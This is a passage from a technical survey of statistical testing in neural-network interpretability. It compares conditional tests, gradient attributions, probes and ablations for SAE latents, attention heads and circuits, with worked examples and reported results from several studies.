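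To find out what the selected units detect, the researchers traced their relevance back to the DNA letters and compared the resulting patterns with a database of 1,019 known motifs. Several matches in the first layer were consistent with known biology. A unit selected for endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut, matched the motif of the protein GATA2, and one selected for the epidermis matched TP73. The network had no information about motifs during training, so the researchers treat this agreement as independent support for the selection. But they looked up only the selected units and reported only the best match for each pattern. The other 240 units might match known motifs just as well, and comparing them too would have shown whether the selection made a difference.

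## Whether association in activations predicts the effect of an intervention

Conditional tests and ablations both depend on how the rest of the network uses a component's activation, so a result from one can imply something about the other. How much it implies depends on which combinations of activations occur in the data.

### When a conditional test settles the question

Let Z be the activations of all the components in one layer, and suppose that Y = F(Z) + noise, where F is the computation after that layer and the noise is independent of Z. Suppose the conditional null is also true for component j. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) uses a standard lemma that conditional independence constrains the outcome only at values that occur together. So for any given values of the other activations, F must be the same at every value of Z_j that occurs with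 them, but it could be anything at other values of Z_j.

Suppose we ablate the component by setting Z_j to z′ and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. If the conditional null is true and z′ occurs naturally alongside each input's other activations, then F(z′, Z_−j) equals F(Z_j, Z_−j), so the ablation has no effect on any input. This is stronger than the intervention null, which only concerns the average effect. For example, if a latent is zero on half of all inputs whatever the values of the other latents, then under the conditional null, setting it to zero changes nothing.

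If the conditional null is false, F must differ between some values of Z_j that occur with the same Z_−j, so some change to the component would change the output on some inputs. But the researcher's ablation might make a different change, and the effects on different inputs might cancel out.

Both conclusions require F to be the network's own computation, so neither applies to Enkhbayar's study, where the outcome was a human label. Both conclusions also require that Z_−j contain no later components, since an ablation would change those too.

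The argument fails when the other activations determine Z_j, as with exact duplicates, because only one value of Z_j then occurs with each Z_−j. It can also fail when Z_j varies a little given Z_−j. In Peters' example, A is spread evenly over two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3. The outcome is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. Given A, B always stays in one cluster, so the conditional null is true for B. Yet setting B to a value from the other cluster would change the outcome by about 10. A second system, in which the outcome depends only on A, would produce exactly the same data.

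The usual ablations don't help someone who has only these recordings. B has a mean of zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both put it in the gap between the clusters, where the recordings give no information about the outcome. Replacing B with its value from a random other input would change the outcome by 10 on about half of the inputs, but it would raise the outcome as often as it lowered it, so the intervention null would be true.

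Zero ablation of an SAE latent is safe only if zero is a common value for it given the values of the other latents. It isn't enough that zero is by far the most common value overall. For example, a latent that detects the name "Mary" is zero on most text, but perhaps never when a second latent for the same name is active.

### What recordings leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study the same gap for small changes to the activations. They write H for the activations at every position in the prompt except the first, F(H) for the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) for the edit that an intervention makes. The quantity they want to estimate is the **attribution**,

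α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where the gradient ∇F(H) gives the change in output per unit of a tiny change in each activation. The attribution is thus the effect the edit would have if F were a straight line around each input. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. They call a statistic observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the activations and the output, which covers correlations, rank tests, probe coefficients and every importance score computed from recordings.

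By their Proposition 1, observational statistics generally can't determine the attribution. Let V be the set of directions formed by combining differences between activations that occur. If the average edit lies even partly outside V, the same recordings are compatible with any attribution, positive or negative.

The proof adds a term to F that is invisible in the recordings. Take a direction ζ perpendicular to V and an activation x₁ that occurs, and define

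F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁).

For every activation x that occurs, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F_ζ gives the same output as F. But its gradient differs from F's by ζ everywhere, which changes the attribution by the product of ζ and the average edit. We can give this change any value by setting ζ to a suitable multiple of the part of the average edit outside V.

Suppose there are only two prompts, with activations (1, 2) and (3, 2) and outputs 1 and 3. The output could equal the first activation, or the first activation plus 100 times the amount by which the second exceeds 2. Raising the second activation by 1 would leave the output unchanged under the first rule and increase it by 100 under the second.

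Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations and measured how much of the edit's length fell outside V. The median share was over 99.9% in all four models. However, they measured it within groups of at most 11 prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, and the activations have thousands, so a share near 100% was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that the range of activations in a larger sample can't be inferred from this result.

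The proposition also assumes very little about F, allowing any smooth function from a class in which one can always add a linear term. A researcher who knew, for instance, that F ignores certain directions could rule out many of these functions. Someone with access to the network can resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient.

### Three sources of error

To turn an association into a prediction about an edit, a researcher could regress the output on a latent's activation and multiply the slope by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this probe-based prediction and the attribution is exactly

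Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

The Stein residual arises because a regression measures a slope across inputs, while the gradient measures the slope at each input. The omitted-variable term arises because the regression also includes the effects of activations that vary with the latent but that the edit doesn't change. The covariance matters when the edit tends to be larger on inputs where the network is more sensitive, which is common with ablation because the size of the edit is the latent's own activation.

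A small example illustrates each term. The table adds the actual average effect of the full edit, which follows from the output formula.

| Source of the error | Activation x | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two identical copies | The second copy | Add 1 to the first copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
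| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The omitted-variable example reuses the toy network with two identical heads. In the covariance example, the probe predicts the actual effect exactly, while the attribution is twice the actual effect because the gradient at x = 2 is steeper than the average slope between x = 2 and zero. So the attribution doesn't always predict a real ablation better than the probe does, and comparing the two requires an experiment.

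### Gradients against probes in four models

Guo and colleagues ran that experiment on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms, arithmetic and IOI. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. They selected most of the latents with FDFI, an importance measure that accounts for correlations between latents, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% within each task.

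For these latents, the median attribution was only 2.8–4.6% of the probe's coefficient. In steering tests that used very small steps and latents with large probe coefficients, the attribution correctly predicted the sign of the effect for all 380 latent–task pairs and predicted its size almost exactly. This result mostly confirms that a derivative predicts the effect of a small step.

Ablating single latents was a harder test. When ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because of how the study scored it. The probe used only the last position in the prompt, while the ablation covered every position except the first. When a latent was inactive at the last position, the probe predicted no change, and the study counted that as a disagreement.

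A later analysis averaged each latent over all positions, which almost eliminated the problem. The probes' predictions still differed in sign from the attribution in about 16% of cases for Llama and 34–54% for the other models, and they were usually several times too large. This comparison was fairer, but its standard was the attribution rather than the real effect of an ablation.

The difference can be large on a single prompt. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the latent that FDFI ranked first to zero raised this to 0.353, while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes well. Both ablations made the right answer more likely, so neither latent is necessary for it on this prompt. Guo and colleagues picked the example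 after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have beaten FDFI on the task, so it isn't evidence of how common such differences are.

They then compared six rules for choosing which latents to ablate. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used each rule to select up to ten latents, then ablated that set on prompts they hadn't used to compute the attributions. They scored each ablation by the absolute value of the average change in log-probability.

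| Rule that the gradient-based rule was compared with | Combinations in which the gradient-based set had the larger effect |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in class means | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 |

The advantage of gradients over FDFI averaged 0.49 standard deviations of the log-probability, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 1.44 when the analysis allowed for variation between tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. So the experiment doesn't clearly show that gradients do better than an observational method that accounts for correlation.

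The scoring also favored the gradient-based rule, which selected for latents whose effects add up in one direction, while the other rules could combine latents that raise the log-probability with latents that lower it. Because the score ignored the sign of the effect, removing a set of latents could score as well by improving the answers as by damaging them. A high score is therefore not evidence of necessity, which Guo and colleagues describe as a broader question than the one they study.

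The attribution is also only a local measure. Steering at five times a latent's maximum activation had an effect per unit that differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 65–74% of the FDFI-selected latents. In Peters' example, F is flat wherever data occur, so B has an attribution of zero even though moving it to the other cluster changes the outcome by 10. An average over prompts can also hide variation between inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can push the output opposite to the intended direction on some inputs.

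### How often an associated latent has the expected effect

Researchers often label a latent by what it is associated with, and the label suggests what removing the latent should do. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often this expectation holds, using SAEs trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It labeled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. It then selected the 150 latents in each of the four layers with the highest enrichment, which is the token's frequency after the latent's activations divided by its overall frequency. The median enrichment of the selected latents was about 55.

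On separate text, the researchers subtracted each latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They counted a latent as supported if predictions worsened significantly more where its own token came next than elsewhere. For each selected latent, they also tested three controls on the same token. The controls came from the same layer and were active about as often and as strongly, but had different labels.

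The test covered 405 of the 600 latents. Most of the others had labels too rare in the new text to test, and 118 of them shared a single label, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from one article.

| Setting | Selected latents supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% |
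| All four | 45% | 0.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. Association was very informative, because a latent chosen for its enrichment was about 90 times as likely to have the expected effect as an equally active latent with another label. But even an extremely strong association did not guarantee the effect, since more than half of the selected latents failed the test. Among the ten most enriched latents in each setting, only 55% passed.

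Some latents may have failed because the test missed a real effect. To check this, the researchers ablated the gradient direction, in which the model's score for the token increases fastest. This should damage that token more than others. In the Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90% of these effects. In the Pythia-410M settings, the ablation often damaged other tokens more (in 93% of cases at layer 8), so the check couldn't validate the test there. Across the two validated settings, the test supported 40% of the selected latents and none of the controls. The gradient direction is an easy case, so the test would probably miss weaker effects more often.

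The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, activating each latent where it was normally inactive. Of the latents, 65% passed this test and 70% passed at least one of the two. They ran no matched controls for this intervention, so it's unclear how many other latents would have passed.

The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after seeing the first results, including how they defined a label and the ablation method. But the first version gave similar figures, 46% for selected latents and 7% for controls, so these choices affect the control rate more than the conclusion.

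Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar pattern with a probe for truthfulness. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond incorrectly to factual statements, then ranked SAE latents once by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights and again by gradient. Ablating 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped the model's answer, from true to false or the reverse, on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped the answer on 6%, and ablating random latents flipped it on 1%.

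Part of this gap came from a crude measure of association. The probe ranking used only the geometry of the weights, without accounting for whether a latent was ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activation into account, intervening on the selected latents flipped 17.6% of the answers.

### When ablation and steering disagree

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested latents in a toy network where the true features are known. The network represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. Bal trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on it, matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, and then ablated that latent to see what changed. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. Only one of those 17 matches was above the standard similarity threshold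 of 0.90, although Bal describes the result as up to 77% of the features that pass it. In a later run, 3 of the 18 matches that passed the threshold in the poor SAE failed in this way, as did 2 of 22 in a good one.

The failures in the good SAE occurred because the network had stored two features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single latent for that line. Latents can't be negative, so this one was active for one feature and inactive for the other. Setting it to zero did nothing to the second feature, but forcing it to a negative value raised that feature strongly.

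This fits the argument about which values occur together. Whenever the second feature was present alone, the latent was already zero, so a researcher could have known from recordings that zero ablation would have no effect. Negative values never occurred, so the recordings contained no information about them. Recording how often each latent was active would have exposed all these failures, so they are stronger evidence against matching by geometry than against tests on activations.

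The audit is small, and the later results come from one training run of a synthetic network with one SAE of each kind. Bal also tested 83 hand-written concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching latent above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was inactive when its concept was present.

### What observational tests are still good for

Guo and colleagues accept that observational scores remain useful for finding candidates. The Pythia experiment supports this. Enrichment reduced thousands of latents to a list, and almost half of the latents tested from it had the expected effect, so such a list is worth testing by ablation.

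There is less reason to screen with recordings when the researcher also has the network, because one backward pass per prompt gives an approximate effect for every latent in a layer. In the four-model study, the latents found this way had larger effects than those found by simple correlations. But gradients miss effects that appear only after a large change, and recordings can reveal some of these because natural inputs often differ a lot. So it makes sense to take candidates from both methods and ablate them all.

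Observational tests are the right tool for claims about what information a layer contains, and an ablation could be misleading. In the truthfulness experiment, ablating the latents that ranked high only on the probe's list shifted the probe's reading by 24%, while ablating the latents on both lists shifted it by only 5% but flipped far more of the model's answers. Anyone using that probe to monitor the model depends on the probe-only latents. They need to know whether those latents carry reliable information about truthfulness on new inputs, and they can test this without changing any activations.

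## Ablation tests against random or matched components

Suppose a researcher ablates head 9.9 on fresh IOI prompts and the logit difference falls by 0.4, more than the margin of 0.36. That supports the claim that the head is necessary, but if ablating almost any head in the same layer lowers the logit difference by about as much, the drop may have little to do with copying names. Ablating almost any component can hurt performance, because most components contribute a little to the output and because the replacement value can leave later layers with combinations of activations that did not occur in training.

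Comparing the candidate with other components changes the null hypothesis from "removing the candidate has no average effect" (the intervention null) to "removing the candidate does no more damage than removing a random component from some reference group" (which we can call the comparison null). In the simplest test, we ablate R random components from the group, count the number b that do at least as much damage as the candidate, and set p = (b + 1)/(R + 1), much like the p-value of the CRT.

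Rejecting the comparison null shows that ablating the candidate has an unusually large effect, not that the candidate is necessary. If a task needs every head in a layer, each head is necessary but none is unusual. If ablations hardly ever change anything, a head can have a larger effect than every random head even though removing it causes a negligible drop in performance. The comparison is most informative when the researcher chose the candidate on other evidence, such as where a head attends. A head chosen because it had the largest ablation effect of all 144 will have a larger effect than most random heads almost by construction.

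### Tests for whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Claudia Shi and colleagues, introduced the first full set of statistical tests for circuits. It treats a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between attention heads and MLP layers (which process each position separately). Removing an edge means replacing the value that travels along it. Removing the whole circuit leaves its complement, all the other edges.

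The **independence** test is based on the idea that removing a circuit should remove all of the network's information about the task. Its null hypothesis is that the score of the remaining network, called the complement, is independent of the full model's score across prompts. The test measures the dependence between the two scores with HSIC, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and compares it with the values obtained after shuffling the full model's scores across prompts.

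The **minimality** test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. For an edge e, let δ(e) be the average absolute change in the circuit's score when that edge is removed. The researchers can't know in advance which edges are superfluous, so they make some by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges, e′. The null hypothesis is that the edge matters, in the sense that

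P(δ(e) > δ(e′)) > 0.9.

They test every edge with a Bonferroni correction, and a single rejection means that the circuit isn't minimal.

The null hypothesis for **partial necessity** is

P(removing the candidate is worse than removing a random circuit) ≤ 0.9.

"Worse" means that the score moves further from the full model's score in either direction, so a circuit whose removal improves the answers could also qualify. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, each built from random paths from the input to the output. If the true probability that removing the candidate is worse than removing a random circuit is exactly 0.9, the number of random circuits for which this holds follows a binomial distribution. The probability that this number is at least 95 is 0.058, and the probability that it is at least 96 is 0.024. At the 5% level, removing the candidate must therefore be worse than removing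 at least 96 of the 100.

This rule is fairly demanding. If removing a candidate is really worse than removing 95% of random circuits, the candidate will pass only 44% of the time. It will pass 80% of the time if the true share is about 97%. The p-value accounts for chance in which circuits were drawn but treats the prompts as fixed, so it doesn't show that the result would hold on new prompts.

The other two tests examine whether the circuit can do the task alone. In the equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the isolated circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts. In the sufficiency test, the researcher tries to show that the circuit reproduces the model's scores more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do.

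### Results for six circuits

Two of the circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the researchers knew the correct circuits. Other groups had discovered the remaining four in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model and the docstring circuit from a four-layer model. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

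| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, against the complement | Partial necessity, against the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

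The paper presents the first three tests as a table of ticks and crosses, and the caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. This must be backwards, because induction has a tick for independence despite a p-value of 0.669, and the appendix counts keeping the null as a pass. The NeurIPS version has the same caption. It is also unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The main text reports a pass, but the appendix reports that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from the reference edges.

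All four discovered circuits did more damage when ablated than random circuits drawn from their complements. This is good evidence that they aren't arbitrary subnetworks, but it isn't surprising, since researchers find such circuits largely by patching activations and keeping the parts that affect the behavior. Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits from the whole model is a harder test because those can include some of its own edges.

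After the minimality failures, the researchers removed edges from each isolated circuit, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the greater-than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges without worsening the circuit's match to the full model. Everything outside the circuit was already ablated, so no outside component could have been compensating for the missing edges.

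### Passing a test by failing to reject

To pass the partial necessity test, a circuit needs evidence in its favor. In the independence, minimality and equivalence tests, the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when there is too little evidence against it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal, so a pass on either test could mean that the circuit is good or that there were too few prompts.

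The induction circuit is the only discovered circuit that passed the independence test, and its dataset has only 40 text sequences. Its HSIC was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed with p-values of 0.01. The greater-than circuit failed even though its HSIC rounds to zero. HSIC values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but these results don't show that the induction circuit's complement retains less about the task than the others do. The induction circuit was also the only one of the four that the researchers tested with zero ablation, the method used to discover it.

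Independence is also an imperfect target. If the complement solved every prompt with exactly the same score, its score would be independent of the model's, and the circuit would pass even though the network didn't need it. A circuit could also fail when its complement had completely lost the ability to do the task. For example, if the model is biased toward common names whatever the context, both scores will be higher on prompts whose right answer is a common name. It would be more direct to choose a score that counts as failing the task and show that the upper confidence bound on the complement's average is below that score.

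The equivalence test has the same structure. Unlike the equivalence tests described earlier, it doesn't require the researcher to reject the hypothesis of a large difference. In practice this did not matter for the discovered circuits, which outscored the full model on only 3–24% of prompts. But the test ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a circuit that scored a thousandth below the model on every prompt would fail as badly as one that couldn't do the task.

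The strict threshold causes a different problem in the minimality test. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, the test used 10,000 reference edges, enough to detect small differences. An edge that mattered more than 88% of the reference edges did would fall significantly short of the 90% threshold and count as unnecessary. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence that edges are superfluous than an experiment that removes them directly.

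### When removing everything does less damage

For IOI and greater-than, removing the complete model had less effect than removing the candidate circuit. This is surprising because random circuits contain more of the candidate's edges as they grow, so one would expect removing them to eventually do at least as much damage.

The replacement values are probably the reason. For these tasks, the researchers took them from a run on a similar prompt with the key words changed, such as 1901 instead of 1973. Replacing every edge gives the model's normal output on the changed prompt. Replacing only the circuit's edges mixes activations from two prompts, which can move the score further from the original than replacing every edge does. Suppose the original logit difference is 3.56, a full replacement brings it to 0, and replacing only the circuit brings it to −1. The squared distances from the original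 are 12.7 and 20.8, so the circuit looks more important than the entire model, although in both cases the model no longer favors the correct answer.

The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, particularly with this kind of replacement. Comparing the circuit with random ones doesn't solve the problem, because a mixture that pushes the score past the level of uninformed guessing can also beat the random circuits.

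### Latents for a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for individual SAE latents. They searched 3.9 million latents in six language models for ones that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. They then ablated latents whose direction closely matches one word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and recorded the change in the model's score for that word.

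The model's scores at each position are for the next token, so if a latent is active on the word "Manhattan" itself, the experiment measures how strongly the model predicts another "Manhattan" right after it. This metric is precise, but few people would have this behavior in mind when they call a latent necessary.

For each single-word latent, the researchers chose five controls from the same SAE. The controls weren't single-word latents, and their average activation when active was within a factor of two of the latent's. The researchers measured the controls' effects at the same positions and on the same word. In each layer, they tested whether the single-word latents lowered the score more than the controls did, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across all 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE family. The difference was significant in 178 of them.

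| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Median change in the word's score | Latents whose word keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
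| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The effects of these controls are easy to exceed, since their median was between 0 and −0.0012 in every row of the table. Removing a control latent that is inactive at the chosen positions changes nothing, and a control matched on typical strength can still be inactive there. The comparison rules out the possibility that the score for "Manhattan" falls no matter which latent is removed, but that was never very likely.

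In a second, more demanding set of controls, Cho and colleagues compared each latent with the five other latents whose alignment with the word's embedding was most similar. They did this because subtracting anything that points in the embedding's direction might lower the word's score, whatever role the latent plays. Subtracting the single-word latents still lowered the score significantly more in eight of the nine layers tested, but the margin was sometimes much smaller. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the single-word latents lowered the score by 1.91 on average and the controls lowered it by 1.32, so over two thirds of the effect wasn't specific to the single-word latents. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.475 and 0.035.

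The match was also poor, especially for Llama, where the controls' cosine similarity to the embedding was typically 0.51 lower than the latent's. Better-matched controls might have reduced the difference further. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers could check this with 315 controls whose similarity was within 0.02 of the latent's, and the difference remained significant in four of five layers.

### How the SAE changes the verdict

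Results for Gemma-3-1B differed between the two SAE families. The single-word latents passed in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents active, so one latent can displace another, while each GemmaScope latent has its own threshold. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for the token "al" (as in "et al.") lowered that token's score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

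Competition between latents doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of latents for the same token, ablating the BatchTopK latents did more damage. But when they compared SAEs of equal size in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ablating latents with individual thresholds did more damage than ablating competing ones (p = 0.036, 142 pairs). They suspect other differences in training are responsible. In the same layer, raising the number of latents that can be active at once from 25 to 100 reduced the average effect of ablation from 0.152 to 0.036, because the representation of each word was spread over more latents.

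Their conclusion that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant is harder to accept. It rests on the last column of the table, which gives the share of latents whose word stays within about twice its previous rank when the researchers read word scores directly from the ablated layer. No computation happens between the ablation and this reading, so the model can't compensate as it does in self-repair. The Llama latents also had by far the largest effect on the final output. The study used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, so its results can't separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model.

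### A difference between groups is not a claim about each latent

Each of the 178 significant results is for a whole layer, not a single latent. Suppose a layer has 100 single-word latents, of which 20 do more damage than any control when ablated and 80 behave exactly like controls. With 500 controls, the rank test that Cho and colleagues used would typically give a p-value of about 0.0008, so the layer would count as significant even though 80 of its latents are no more necessary than random ones.

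The real data show a smaller difference than the headline suggests. Based on the rank statistic for controls matched to within 0.02, a randomly chosen single-word latent lowers the score more than a randomly chosen control about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The p-value is so small, around 10⁻¹⁹, because the test pools hundreds of latents.

The paper also reports how many latents changed their word's score by more than 0.1 in either direction. The share was 58% for numbers and 38% for function words such as "the", but only 13% for ordinary nouns, which make up about half of the latents. Across the five categories it lists, the share is about 15%, so for most of these latents the evidence doesn't support a claim of necessity, even with a margin as small as 0.1.

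To make claims about individual latents, a researcher would need a p-value or confidence interval for each one, based on variation across prompts and corrected for the number of latents. The layer tests can't provide this because they treat the latents as the sample.

### One random set can be unlucky

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a case in which random components seemed to matter more than the candidates. The paper studies Geneformer, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Researchers often interpret attention between two genes in such a model as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships. The behavior metric was how well the model's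 attention predicted which genes would respond when experimenters suppressed another gene, measured by AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking).

The full model scored 0.704. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 "regulatory" heads did not significantly lower the score (0.701 to 0.704), but removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697 (p < 10⁻⁸). Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are less important than random heads.

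The supplementary results weaken this conclusion:

| Heads removed | Drop for regulatory heads | Drop for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

With 50 heads, the order reverses, although neither drop is significant. Removing 50 random heads also did less damage than removing 10, which suggests that the particular draw mattered more than the number of heads. The table lists one random set per size. The tiny p-value comes from variation across 280 gene suppressions, so it shows that those 20 heads had an effect, but not that random sets of 20 usually do. The partial necessity test instead samples random circuits, which a claim about random circuits in general requires.

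The position of the heads may explain the rest. Removing all the heads in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, changed the score by exactly zero. This would be expected if the score came from attention in layer 13, which Kendiukhov used for the main analysis, because nothing computed afterwards could affect it. Attention in late layers matched the regulatory database best, so many of the top-ranked heads may have come too late to affect the score. About 70% of randomly chosen heads would come from earlier layers. Random heads from the same layers as the regulatory ones would have been a fairer control.

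The choice of metric also matters. In a related experiment, Kendiukhov replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with uniform attention. This changed the model's final output 23 times as much for the regulatory heads as for the same number of random heads, which Kendiukhov takes as evidence that the intervention worked. The regulatory heads therefore looked far more important than random ones when measured by their effect on the final output.

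### Many random sets, matched by layer

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used much stronger controls. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers questions about images. Researchers often look for "visual heads" in such models by ranking heads according to how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag varied this ranking in 12 ways and took the top 100 heads each time, about 9% of the total. For each set, they drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

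One study tested necessity by preventing sets of attention heads from attending to an image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about it. The two sets with the largest effects had been identified from questions such as "Find the truck", using attention measured from the words of the question. Masking these sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 11 percentage points, from 99.5%. Masking 250 random sets had an average effect close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the effects of the identified sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations from the random average. The average probability of the right answer was still about 88% after masking, so the model depended only partly on these heads.

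The 250 draws were needed for a result to be significant after correction for 12 tests. At the 5% level, this takes at least 239 random sets. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large. Kadir and Sonntag drew only 20 sets for each of the other ten rankings, so none of those results could have been significant after correction, however large the effect.

Another control tested whether disrupting any large set of heads would give the same result. Masking the image attention of 400 random heads lowered the right answer's probability by only 1 point. Masking the same heads' attention to text was far more disruptive, lowering performance on a text-only question by 78 points. Masking the image attention of the 100 heads that attend most to images also had almost no effect, so heavy attention to the image wasn't enough to make a set of heads necessary.

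The results for steering were very different. The researchers forced the heads to attend to one of four pictures and measured how far this moved the model's answer toward that picture. None of the 12 discovered sets did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and the discovered sets from −0.30 to +0.17. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each used a single random set as the control. Because steering scores vary so widely, comparing against one random set could make almost any discovered set look impressive or useless. Kadir and Sonntag also used one random set per comparison when they extended the tests to five other models, so those comparisons deserve less weight.

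The steering result depended on the choice of control. When the random heads also had to match the discovered heads' attention to images, four of the 12 discovered sets beat all 20 controls. The matching was only approximate, and the p-values of 0.048 are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a study that used only these controls might have reported a success.

A component can beat every control and still have a very small effect. In another version of the necessity test, the researchers hid either the relevant picture or another one from the heads, so that general damage would cancel out. The largest possible score was 0.716. One set of heads scored 0.001 and still beat all 100 of its random sets, because their scores were even closer to zero. A minimum effect size chosen in advance would have excluded it.

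A set of components can be necessary as a whole even when ablating only some of them has no detectable effect. When two rankings of attention heads both measured attention from the question, the heads they shared were necessary as a group, but ablating random subsets of 9 to 29 of those heads had no detectable effect. Testing the heads one at a time would probably have shown no effect either.

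## Error control for many ablations examined as the data arrive

In ablation experiments, researchers rarely decide in advance which components to test and how many prompts to run, although most of the tests described so far assume that they do. A researcher might ablate 89 latents on 50 prompts each, drop the ones that do nothing, test the promising ones on more prompts, and stop when an effect becomes significant.

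Checking ordinary p-values repeatedly as the data arrive raises the false positive rate above the chosen significance level. Suppose an ablation has no effect on average, and the researcher tests for one at the 5% level after every 50 prompts, up to 500. At least one of the ten tests will be significant about 19% of the time. If the researcher keeps adding prompts and testing without limit, a false positive is certain eventually.

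### Betting against the null

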